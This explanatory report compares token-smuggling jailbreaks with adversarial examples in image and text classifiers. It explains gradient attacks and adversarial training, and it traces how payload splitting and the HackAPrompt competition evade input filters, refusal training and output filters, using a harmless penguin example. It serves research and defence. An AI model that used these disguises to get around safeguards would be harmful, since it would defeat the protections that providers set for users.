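# Token-smuggling jailbreaks and adversarial examples: how two kinds of attack on neural networks compare

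## Language models, tokens and safety training

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a neural network get it wrong, even though the correct answer has not changed. A jailbreak is an input that makes a chat model produce content its safeguards are supposed to prevent. In token smuggling, a type of jailbreak, the attacker disguises a forbidden request by splitting, encoding or rewording it, and the model still understands it. Researchers had studied adversarial examples for most of a decade, largely in image recognition, before chat models came into wide use. How many of their findings apply to token smuggling depends on whether the two attacks are the same underlying problem or only look similar.

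The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a tabby cat in labsix's *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017). The group changed the pixels slightly, and InceptionV3, an image-recognition network from Google, labels the result as guacamole. Anish Athalye, who published code for making such a picture, describes the altered cat as visually indistinguishable from the original, yet the network gives "guacamole" a high probability.

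As an example of token smuggling, suppose an assistant's makers have forbidden it to discuss penguins. When someone asks where penguins nest, it declines. The same person then sends the word "penguins" in two pieces, asks the assistant to put them together, and repeats the question. This time the assistant answers, even though the question's meaning hasn't changed.

### Classifiers and gradients

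InceptionV3 is a classifier, a function from inputs to labels. Its input is a picture represented as a list of numbers, with three colour values for each pixel, so a picture of 299 by 299 pixels is a list of 268,203 numbers. From these, the network computes a score for each of a thousand categories, and the category with the highest score becomes the label.

The function's behavior depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, developers feed the network pictures whose labels they know and measure how wrong its scores are (the error, or loss). They then use calculus to work out which direction to shift each weight to reduce the error, and shift it a little that way.

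The same calculation works on the picture. With the weights held fixed, it finds how much the error would rise or fall if each pixel value went up slightly. The resulting list is the gradient of the error with respect to the input, and it gives the direction in which a small change to the picture raises the error fastest. Andrej Karpathy's blog post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* describes the gradient as what happens to the score of a given class when a pixel is wiggled. An attacker who knows this for every pixel can change the whole picture in tiny steps that raise the score for "guacamole".

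### Tokens

A language model is also a function, but it takes text. Before the text reaches the network, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are often whole short words or parts of longer ones, and replaces each token with a number. The network takes the sequence of numbers and returns, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the network again. A chat model produces its whole answer this way, one token at a time.

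Developers usually build the vocabulary with an algorithm called byte-pair encoding. The algorithm starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a body of text, and merges that pair into a new token, which it adds to the vocabulary. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches its planned size (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025, *Adversarial Tokenization*). The tokenizer splits new text by applying the same merges in the same order, so a given string always produces the same sequence of tokens, called its canonical tokenization.

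Meta's Llama 3 models have [p, enguin] as the canonical tokenization of "penguin", but their vocabulary also contains the pieces of [peng, uin], which spell the same word. Seven letters have six gaps between them, so there are at most 2^6 = 64 ways to split the word, and fewer in practice because every piece has to be in the vocabulary. The number of possible tokenizations of a sentence grows exponentially with its length.

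The model normally gets only one of these, because the tokenizer processed its training text and also processes whatever a user types into a chat window. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can skip the tokenizer and give the network [peng, uin] directly. The network then receives different numbers for the same letters.

### Pretraining, instruction tuning and safety training

Unlike most companies, the Allen Institute for AI publishes what goes into each stage of training for its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the quantities.

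Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The network learns to predict the next token on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code and other text. Two shorter stages follow, one of 100 billion tokens with extra mathematics, code and question answering, and one of 50 or 100 billion tokens with many long documents. The result is a base model, which has learned languages, facts and odd spellings but only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions.

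Instruction tuning trains the base model to answer requests. Developers first train it on example requests paired with good responses. The Instruct version of Olmo 3 used 2,152,112 of these examples. They then show the model a better and a worse response to the same request and adjust its weights to favour the better one. Finally, the model writes its own responses, a program or another model scores them, and training reinforces those that score well.

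Safety training teaches the model to refuse certain requests. It builds on the ability to follow instructions but need not be a separate stage. The Olmo team, for example, mixed safety examples into the instruction-tuning data. By the team's counts, 110,295 of the 2.15 million requests, or about 5 per cent, concern safety. The share is about 10 per cent in the paired responses.

Not all of these prompts call for a refusal, because a model also has to learn when to answer. One of the collections that the Olmo team used comes from *WildGuard* (2024), a project that built tools for moderating chat models. *WildGuard* took 9,491 prompts from earlier public datasets, and more than 7,000 of them were harmless.

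Safety training uses very little data compared with pretraining. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put Olmo 3's pretraining at 5.93 trillion tokens and all training after the base model at 45 billion. If safety examples make up 4 or 5 per cent of the later examples and are about as long as the rest, they come to roughly 2 billion tokens, or one for every 3,000 tokens of pretraining. This rough estimate is probably too high, since refusals tend to be short and worked mathematics is long.

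The safety material is also narrower. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) describe existing safety datasets as heavily centred on English language and culture, although the models can read far more than English. They gave eight open models harmful requests in English and in translation, across 60 languages. Olmo 3.1 32B complied with none of the 200 English originals and with 13.7 per cent of the translations. This pattern did not hold for every model. Llama 3.3 complied more often in English, and Qwen3.5 hardly ever complied in any language.

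The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that later stages only bring this knowledge to the surface. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested it by looking for the shortest program that would adapt a trained model to a task, and for some tasks 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. Critics of the hypothesis reply that reaching a model's best performance often takes much more training. The experiments covered mathematics, translation and instruction following, so they bear on refusal only by analogy. If the hypothesis holds for the toy assistant, its knowledge of penguins was in the weights before anyone trained it to decline, and stayed there afterwards.

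Developers can start safety work during pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) compares models whose developers started it at different points.

### Refusals and filters

When the assistant declines to discuss penguins, the model itself has processed the question and written a refusal. Many services also put an input filter in front of the model, a separate program that screens the text and can block a question before the model receives it. The filter can be a simple list of banned words or a specially trained language model, such as the moderation model from *WildGuard*. A model of this kind is a classifier, like InceptionV3, and assigns text a label such as "harmful" or "harmless".

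The split-up penguin question has to get past both a word list, which fails if the banned word never appears in one piece, and the model's safety training, which fails if the model puts the word together and answers. From outside it can be hard to tell which safeguard blocked a question, and published figures often do not separate them. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), which compares 79 models, counts a block by the provider as a refusal.

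### Access and attack success rate

Attackers differ in how much access they have to a system. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a white-box attack as one by an attacker with full knowledge of the system. Access to the weights matters most here because it lets the attacker compute gradients, which Athalye's cat required. White-box access is a strong assumption, which researchers make to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can typically only send inputs and look at the answers. The penguin trick works this way, through a chat window. Gray-box attacks lie in between, for instance when the attacker knows the network's design but not its weights.

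The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. This definition doesn't settle what counts as an attempt. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many studies count a request as a success if any one of several tries works. If a single try succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack that works on 1 per cent of tries therefore has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

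Chouldechova and colleagues describe a paper that reported 89 per cent for its own method and 31 per cent for a rival. The first figure was based on the best of 392 answers per request, and the second on a single answer. The two percentages measure different things, so the gap between them does not show which method is stronger.

### Language models as judges

Testing an attack also requires deciding whether each attempt succeeded. This is trivial for the cat, because a program can compare the right label, "cat", with the network's label, "guacamole". *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) contrasts such tasks with open-ended language, where no list of right answers exists. A reply to a request about penguins could be a refusal, a change of subject, half the facts, or all of them inside a short story.

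Human experts can sort such replies, but they are slow and expensive, and a modern study produces thousands. According to Mu (2026), *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, early studies looked for stock refusal phrases at the start of a reply and counted everything else as a success, even a reply that rambled without apologising. Classifiers for toxic language can miss harmful answers that use neutral words. Researchers therefore often use another language model to judge, from the request and the reply, whether the reply gave real help.

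Mu ran six published judges on replies that people had already labelled. On a set of 400, the best judge agreed with the human labels 92 per cent of the time. A second, harder set of 330 contained no outright refusals. In that set, people had labelled as failures more than a third of the replies that the JailbreakBench judge classified as successes. One cause, according to *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), is that judges overrate replies that promise a step-by-step guide and then stop.

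*A Coin Flip for Safety* is much harsher, finding that judges do only slightly better than chance. Its human labellers, however, saw only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This filtering removed the easy refusals, so the result reflects how judges perform on difficult cases and is little guide to their accuracy on a normal mix.

Errors of this kind do not always spoil a comparison. In the study of 79 models, a keyword judge and a language-model judge gave different success rates but ranked the models in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Errors can mislead when they are uneven across the systems being compared. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which jailbreaks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80 per cent of the replies from each correctly. Because the judge produces more false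 positives for one system and more false negatives for the other, the measured success rates are 60 and 46 per cent.

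## Adversarial examples: small changes that force a wrong classification

With image classifiers, researchers can define a successful attack exactly. Let f be the classifier, x an input and y its correct label, and let C(x) be the set of altered versions of x that the attacker may use. An adversarial example is an x′ in C(x) whose correct label is still y, but for which f(x′) ≠ y. For Athalye's picture, y is "cat" and f(x′) is "guacamole". That attack was targeted, meaning the attacker chose the wrong label in advance. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label counts as a success.

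A classifier is robust at x if C(x) contains no adversarial example. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, express robustness as the largest change in output that any member of C(x) can cause. They note that computing this exactly is NP-hard in most practical settings. It is therefore usually infeasible for large networks, so researchers run attacks instead. A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust at x, but a failed one may only mean that the search missed an adversarial example.

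### The perturbation bound

No program can check whether y is still correct for x′, because that depends on what a person would see. Researchers therefore make C(x) so small that the label should not change. Most often they require that no colour value change by more than a fixed amount ε, so that |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, which is a bound in the maximum norm (ℓ∞). For small colour pictures, ε is usually 8/255. Image files generally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may shift each value by at most 8 steps, about 3 per cent of the range. Other studies bound the Euclidean length of the whole change (ℓ2), which permits larger shifts in a few pixels.

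Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a classifier has no good reason to react to changes smaller than the precision of its data. A picture with 8 bits per value, for example, has already lost anything finer than 1/255 of the range. A bound of 8/255 allows larger changes and relies on people not noticing or not caring. How large the bound can be depends on the pictures. For handwritten digits, which are almost pure black and white, the same paper allows changes of a quarter of the range, and people can still read the digits.

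The bound also keeps the test meaningful. Without it, an attacker could swap the cat for a photograph of guacamole and "fool" any classifier.

Although the bound stands in for human perception, it excludes many changes that would leave the label correct. Vassilev and colleagues describe black and white stickers that made a classifier misread road signs. These stickers change the pixels they cover by far more than 8/255. They also report a study in which researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring rather than gradients. The bound can also allow changes that do alter what people see, which affects the CIFAR-10 results below.

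### The one-step gradient attack

Goodfellow and colleagues derive their attack on a linear classifier, where the arithmetic is exact. Such a classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The classifier answers "cat" if the score s is positive and "not cat" otherwise. If the attacker adds a small change ηᵢ to each input, the score changes by w₁η₁ + … + wₙηₙ. To lower the score as far as the bound allows, the attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight by ε and raises every input that has a negative weight by ε, so ηᵢ = −ε · sign(wᵢ). Each of these changes lowers the score, and the total drop is ε · m · n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights and n is the number of inputs.

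If a linear classifier has 10,000 inputs with weights of size 0.01, an attacker can change each input by 8/255, or about 0.0314, in the direction that lowers the score. Each change lowers the score by only 0.000314, but together they lower it by about 3.1. A picture that scored +2 now scores about −1.1, and its label flips. With 100 inputs and the same weights, the score falls by only 0.03, from 2 to 1.97, and the label stays the same.

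The bound limits each input separately, but the score adds up the effects of all of them, so the attacker's influence grows with the number of inputs even though the limit on each one stays the same. Ten thousand inputs is not many for an image. InceptionV3, for example, takes 268,203. The comparison overstates how safe a classifier with few inputs is, because it holds the weights at 0.01, and a classifier that takes only 100 inputs might well have larger weights.

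The direction of the change matters as much as the number of inputs. If the attacker raised or lowered each of the 10,000 inputs at random, most of the effects would cancel out, and the score would typically move by ε · m · √n, again about 0.03. A classifier can therefore withstand random noise and still fail when an attacker chooses a change of the same size.

A neural network has no single list of weights to read off, but the gradient of the error with respect to the input does the same job. The attacker computes it once and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the error:

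x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here L is the error and θ the network's weights. Goodfellow and colleagues call this the fast gradient sign method. On handwritten digits, with a bound of 0.25, it made one small neural network misclassify 89.4 per cent of the altered pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in the wrong answers.

A single-step attack relies on the gradient at x still pointing the right way at x′. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) instead use projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many smaller steps. After each step, they move any pixel that has left the allowed range back to the edge of that range and recompute the gradient. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures and got very similar error values nearly every time, so they conjectured that no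 other gradient-based attack would do much better.

An attacker without white-box access can estimate the gradient by querying the model repeatedly. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

### Discovery and rival explanations

Adversarial examples are older than deep learning. Vassilev and colleagues trace early cases to 2004, when two research groups demonstrated them against linear spam filters. In 2013, Biggio's and Szegedy's groups independently used gradients to find them. Szegedy's group coined the term and was the first to report them in deep networks for image recognition.

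For a picture x and a wrong label t, Szegedy's group looked for the smallest change r, measured by Euclidean length, that made the network classify x + r as t. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports that the group used numerical optimisation because sampling at random near the picture was an inefficient way to find such changes. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the altered pictures looked the same as the originals to the human eye. Often the same altered picture also fooled other networks with different designs or different training data. This is called transfer, and it lets an attacker compute the change on one model and use it against another whose weights are secret.

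Researchers first suspected that adversarial examples arose from the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, made worse by overfitting. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that near-linear behaviour over many inputs is enough to produce them. Designers build networks from parts that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. As evidence, Goodfellow and colleagues showed that an attack based on a linear approximation of the network works well. Plain linear classifiers are vulnerable too. Under attack, the error rate of one classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s rose from 1.6 per cent to 99 per cent.

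*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network is linear between a picture and its adversarial version. Many networks divide the input space into a large number of small regions and are exactly linear within each, so one can count the regions a straight line crosses. If the assumption were strictly true, the two pictures would lie in the same region. They did not, and the path in the attack direction crossed more regions than a path in a random direction. This refutes the strict assumption but is less of a problem for the argument that many small effects add up, which only requires the network's slope to be broadly similar across the regions along the path.

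*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) attributes adversarial examples to the data. Training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people use it. Ears and a tail predict "cat", but so might a faint texture that nobody notices. For a task where each picture x has a label y of +1 or −1, the paper defines a feature as a function g from pictures to numbers. The feature is useful if y · g(x) is positive on average. It is non-robust if an attacker can make that average negative by making the worst allowed change to every picture. A network that relies on such features will be accurate on ordinary pictures but easy to attack.

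Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They took a training picture, say of a dog, and altered it slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat. They then added it to a new training set with the label "cat". To a person, every picture in this set looks mislabelled. They trained a fresh network on the set and tested it on normal pictures with correct labels. If the alterations were meaningless quirks of the first network, the new one should have learned nothing useful. But it classified 63.3 per cent of the test pictures correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent for normal training.

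In that version the wrong labels were random, so traces of the visible content could have helped a little. A second version ruled this out by always giving images of a given class the same wrong label, so a network relying on what people see would learn to answer incorrectly. Accuracy on normal pictures was still 43.7 per cent. This is strong evidence that adversarial changes can carry real information about the classes. It would also explain transfer, since two networks trained on similar data would pick up the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that all adversarial examples arise this way, and they cite Nakkiran, who constructed some that teach a new network nothing. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether patterns extracted from networks trained on labels should count as useful features in general.

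Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose a newer explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They start from the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features must overlap slightly, and activating one feature also activates others a little. This interference is small on normal inputs, but an attacker can activate many overlapping features by a tiny amount each, until their combined effect on a target feature is large. These effects add up as in the linear example, with features in place of pixels.

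Gorton and Lewis trained toy networks that had to represent 100 features with only 20 units. Networks whose features overlapped more were generally more vulnerable, and training them to resist attacks reduced the overlap. In a real image classifier, they could test only whether this training reduced overlap, and they could measure overlap only indirectly. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) finds that such overlap is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

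The explanations may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that a network trained to resist attacks drops its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and needs less overlap between them. The network dropped exactly the non-robust features when tested on synthetic data where those features were known beforehand. The paper still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open question.

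### Attacks on text classifiers

Researchers soon tried the same idea on text. Hosseini and colleagues showed in 2017 that minor edits to spacing and punctuation inside words, made without using gradients, could sharply change the toxicity score that Google's Perspective tool gave a comment. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used gradients to attack a network that processed news stories letter by letter and sorted them into four topics. Changing one letter of the word "mood" in a story about Soweto's centenary moved the label from "World" to "Sci/Tech".

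A letter can't be changed slightly, only replaced with a different one. *HotFlip* represents each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking which character it is, so replacing a letter means moving the 1. A single gradient calculation then estimates how much each possible replacement would raise the error. The attack follows the most promising replacements, keeping several candidate texts as it goes. It fooled the classifier on more than 90 per cent of the stories, even when the researchers counted only wrong answers given with at least 90 per cent confidence. The changes barely affected human readers, whose median accuracy at naming the topic fell from 87.5 to 85.7 per cent.

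Fooling a classifier by replacing whole words was much harder. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review changes the classifier's answer, but it also changes the correct answer, so the result is not an adversarial example. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed only replacements with a similar meaning and the same part of speech. Under these rules, they fooled a film-review classifier on just 2 per cent of the reviews it had got right.

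Text thus lacks two properties that make images easy to attack. First, no simple numerical limit on changes reliably preserves meaning, because swapping one word can reverse a sentence. Second, text cannot be changed gradually. The gradient describes the effect of very small steps, but every edit to a text is a jump, so the estimate may be wrong. Checking every combination quickly becomes impossible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^18 ways to replace three tokens in a sentence of twenty. Gradient-guided searches later produced adversarial suffixes for chat models, but Schwinn and colleagues judge that automated attacks on language models are still much less reliable than attacks on image classifiers.

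### Adversarial training

The best-studied defence is to train the network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues state the aim as a minimum-maximum problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of allowed changes, such as those that alter each pixel value by at most 8/255. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the change δ that causes the largest error for a given picture and the current weights. The outer minimum is the developer's problem of choosing weights that keep this largest error small on average. In practice, the training program alternates between the two. For each batch of pictures, it attacks the current network with PGD, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered pictures. It attacks the adjusted network on the next batch, so the adversarial examples are always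 computed against the latest weights.

If the inner maximum for a picture were computed exactly and found to be small, no allowed change could fool the network on that picture. PGD only approximates the maximum, so the result is strong evidence of robustness but not a proof. The strength of the attack used in training also matters, because networks trained on one-step attacks often remain vulnerable to attacks with many steps. Goodfellow and colleagues trained with their one-step method and cut the error rate under that same attack from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. When they trained on random noise of the same size, the error stayed near 90 per cent, as one would expect if random changes mostly cancel.

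The many-step version, in its common ten-step form, makes each round of training take nine times as much computation as a normal one, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. With methods that need less computation, the network can abruptly lose its resistance to stronger attacks during training. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), one such method collapsed in about half of its runs without a safeguard. With it, a small network classified about 50 per cent of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly under attack.

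### The CIFAR-10 record

That percentage is the network's robust accuracy, the share of test pictures it classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each one within the bound. CIFAR-10 with a bound of 8/255 has become the standard test. Mądry and colleagues reached 46 per cent on this test in 2017, measured with their own attacks.

Early figures of this kind were often too high, because a defence can disrupt an attack without making the network robust. Nicholas Carlini demonstrates this in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, using a defence published at a leading security conference. The attack used in the defence's own paper raised the network's accuracy on the tested pictures to 100 per cent. Carlini reversed the attack's direction by changing one character of the code, and accuracy fell to 5 per cent. Researchers now mostly report results under AutoAttack, a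 fixed combination of four attacks introduced in 2020, and the public leaderboard RobustBench ranks models by it.

When AutoAttack appeared, the best results had been rising at a roughly steady rate. Carlini recalls that if that trend had continued, they would have reached about 90 per cent by the time of the talk, some four years later. They levelled off instead, despite some 9,000 papers on adversarial examples in ten years, and Carlini warned alignment researchers against repeating that history.

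The record stood at about 71 per cent in 2023. Bartoldson and colleagues raised it to 73.71 per cent in 2024 with a larger network and 500 million training pictures, most of them synthetic. Later that year, *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reached 75.28 per cent by modifying an already trained network. The method replaces internal values close to their average with that average. This removes small variations that an attacker could exploit and barely reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures.

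In July 2026 that was still the best CIFAR-10 result on RobustBench, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). The leaderboard's entries for this test run only to 2024, so the lack of progress may partly reflect fading interest in the benchmark. The network behind that result classifies 93.6 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, against 99.5 per cent for the best network trained without regard to attacks. The 98 robust models on the leaderboard average 12 percentage points below that best network. Some of this gap comes from older designs, but the robust models still average 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. Both of the main explanations based on features predict this loss of accuracy, because a network that gives up useful but fragile patterns has fewer patterns to use.

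More computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off near 90 per cent. Even getting close to that would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can read images, then tried to classify the 2,629 altered test pictures that the team's best network had got wrong. By the team's criteria, 727 no longer showed the original object clearly enough for the label to fit. In some of these, the attack had produced a convincing picture of something else, which misled most of the people as well as the network. Such pictures satisfy the bound of 8/255 but are not adversarial examples, because y is no longer the correct label. Assuming that people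 would recognise every picture the network got right, their accuracy on the whole altered test set would be about 90 per cent, close to where the curves level off. Removing the 727 pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7 to 79.5 per cent and the human estimate to 96.5. That still leaves a gap of 17 points, although three raters from the research team are a small sample.

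## Token smuggling: what the term covers and how it works

Token smuggling, unlike adversarial examples, has no formal definition. A ChatGPT user came up with the name, and researchers have since applied it to several techniques.

In early 2023, Reddit user u/Nin_kat posted a jailbreak to the site's ChatGPT forum. Learn Prompting, an online guide to writing prompts, gives the post's title as "New jailbreak based on virtual functions - smuggle illegal tokens to the backend". The virtual functions are code that the model only pretends to run. In web software, the backend is the part that users do not see, so the title presumably refers to getting forbidden words past a filter to the model behind it. "Token" seems to mean little more than "word" here, because a chat user does not choose how the tokenizer splits the text.

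According to Learn Prompting, the original attack was a fill-in-the-blank puzzle. The user typed the beginning of a banned word, had the model complete it, and then used the result in a request. The user's message never contained the whole word, even split into pieces.

Alex Albert collected such prompts from Reddit and other forums on a website, Jailbreak Chat, where visitors could vote on them (Fortune, 2023). In March 2023, four days after OpenAI announced GPT-4, the online magazine Pirate Wires (2023) described a "token smuggling" jailbreak for it. In the magazine's definition, which differs from the Reddit version, the user breaks up the tokens and the model pieces them together only after starting its answer.

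### Payload splitting

In *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2023) describe a similar trick, payload splitting, which they drew from computer security. The payload of malware is the part that does the damage. Malware authors sometimes split it into smaller parts that don't set off the defences on their own.

Kang and colleagues argue that the same idea works on chat models because a model that follows instructions behaves somewhat like a computer. It can store a piece of text under a name, join two pieces, carry out steps in order, and choose between steps based on a condition. In a harmless demonstration, they split a request for a Twitter thread on inflation into two parts and gave both to ChatGPT, which wrote out the joined request and then the thread.

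They then tested splitting against OpenAI's three safeguards: an input filter, an output filter that screened the model's answers, and the model's own training to give a useless reply. The researchers wrote 25 scenarios covering five kinds of misuse and counted an attack as successful only if it triggered none of the safeguards. Thirteen scenarios, including all those about scams and fake product promotion, got through without any disguise, so they couldn't be used to test splitting. Splitting worked in 11 of the other 12. OpenAI later blocked many of the specific prompts.

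It is hard to tell how much of this success came from the splitting, because the template also asked the model to imagine an unrestricted system, which is a form of role-play. The researchers took up to nine attempts to write each prompt, so the figures are for refined prompts.

Kang and colleagues conclude more broadly that an input filter is limited in what it can stop if it does not run the model. In general, the only way to find out what a sufficiently complex program will do is to run it, and they suggest that the same holds for prompts. The formal basis for this is the undecidability of the halting problem, which means that no single method can determine for every program whether it will ever finish. This result does not make any particular disguise hard to detect. A filter can easily join two halves of a word, for example, if its developers thought to include that step. The argument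 is more convincing as a warning that developers will not anticipate every disguise.

### The HackAPrompt competition

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) treats payload splitting and token smuggling as one technique. It describes a competition that ran in May and June 2023, in which more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts to attack GPT-3, ChatGPT and FlanT5-XXL.

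Each of the ten challenges placed the competitor's text inside a developer's instructions for an ordinary task, such as translating a sentence into Spanish. The competitor had to make the model ignore the task and produce exactly the phrase "I have been PWNED", or in one case reveal a secret key. The organisers chose these targets because they were harmless and a program could check them without a judge. Shorter prompts earned more points, and success against ChatGPT counted double.

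Competitors solved nine challenges within the first few days. Nobody solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis. In the practice area, 7.7 per cent of the 560,161 prompts worked, compared with 83.2 per cent of the 41,596 submitted for scoring. Most of this gap probably arose because competitors could test prompts first and submit the ones that worked.

Two of the nine solved challenges banned certain words or letters. The seventh rejected any message containing "pwned" or one of several similar words. The ninth banned the letters in "pwned" and put a backslash before every character. These two attracted the most attempts in the practice area. Competitors interviewed afterwards described the eighth as easy because it had no such filter. Even a crude word list therefore slowed attackers down, although they got past both filters.

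Schulhoff and colleagues compiled a taxonomy of 29 techniques from the prompts and earlier research. While removing duplicates, they found that "payload splitting" and "token smuggling" had similar definitions, so they used "payload splitting" as the heading and listed "token smuggling" as another name for it. They classed payload splitting as task deflection, in which the attacker hides one task inside another. They put encodings, typos and translation in a separate group called obfuscation.

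This classification does not fit the term's history very well. u/Nin_kat introduced token smuggling as a fill-in-the-blank attack, but the paper lists fill-in-the-blank attacks under their own heading, beside payload splitting. The paper also separates token smuggling from its obfuscation group, while Learn Prompting, which the paper's lead author founded, describes token smuggling and obfuscation as roughly the same.

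### Narrow and wide senses

Token smuggling, in the narrow sense, means splitting a word or request into parts that the model rejoins. More broadly, it covers any way of disguising text so that the model can still read it but a safeguard misses it.

Vassilev and colleagues use the narrow sense in their terminology for the US standards institute. They sort disguises into four groups and place token smuggling in the third:

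| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Special encoding | Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as ordinary characters |
| Character transformation | simple ciphers, Morse code, symbols in place of letters |
| Word transformation | Pig Latin, synonyms, payload splitting or "token smuggling" |
| Prompt-level transformation | translation into a less common language |

All four come under mismatched generalization, which means that a model can interpret kinds of input that its safety training did not cover. The list closely follows a passage in *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), including the example of writing "pilfer" for "steal". Wei and colleagues in turn credit the name "token smuggling" to u/Nin_kat's post. The agreement between the two works is therefore weak evidence that the field has settled on the narrow sense.

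Other researchers group the same disguises differently. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) puts rare languages, ciphers, words drawn with keyboard characters, and text inside images under mismatched generalization. It discusses typos and synonyms under adversarial robustness, along with adversarial suffixes.

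From here on, this report uses "token smuggling" in the wide sense and "payload splitting" for the narrow one. Neither term covers feeding a model an unusual tokenization of unchanged text, such as [peng, uin] for "penguin", because the forbidden word is still in the text.

### The penguin example step by step

Suppose the toy assistant has three safeguards. An input filter blocks any message that contains the string "penguin", safety training teaches the model to decline questions about penguins, and an output filter blocks any answer that contains the same string.

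When a user asks where penguins nest, the input filter finds the banned word and blocks the message, so the model never receives it. If the developers switch off the filter, the model receives the question and declines to answer.

The user now tries payload splitting. The new message contains "pen" and "guins" in separate places, with a request to join them and say where these birds nest. The input filter searches for "penguin" but does not carry out the instruction to join the two halves, so it finds no match and lets the message through.

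The developers could add fragments to the list. Banning "peng" and "guin" would catch every way of cutting "penguin" in two. But banning "guin" also blocks questions about guinea pigs, and a user can still cut the word into three. Each added fragment blocks more innocent messages.

The model then has to infer what the user wants from the pieces and the instruction. The words "birds" and "nest" elsewhere in the message help by narrowing down the subject. The model can decline before it writes anything if its training to refuse penguin questions also covers questions in this form.

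If the model follows the instruction instead, it may begin by writing the joined word. The model's output feeds back into its input, which now contains "penguins" in plain form. The model could still decline at this point, but it is less likely to because it has already begun to answer. The timing in Pirate Wires' definition matters because, as Peláez-González and colleagues note, models tend to refuse at the start of a reply and are likely to complete one that has begun to comply.

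The output filter runs last. It blocks an answer that begins "Penguins nest" because the answer contains the banned word, even if the user split the question. To get past this filter, the user would also have to get the model to disguise its answer or avoid naming the birds.

Even if the disguised message gets past the safeguards, the attempt can fail because the model may not understand it. Wei and colleagues sorted replies into refusals, harmful answers on the topic, and unclear replies, which included misunderstandings. GPT-4's replies were unclear 28 per cent of the time when they split the sensitive words in harmful requests, and 62 per cent of the time when they used a simple letter-substitution cipher.

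### Beating a filter and beating a refusal

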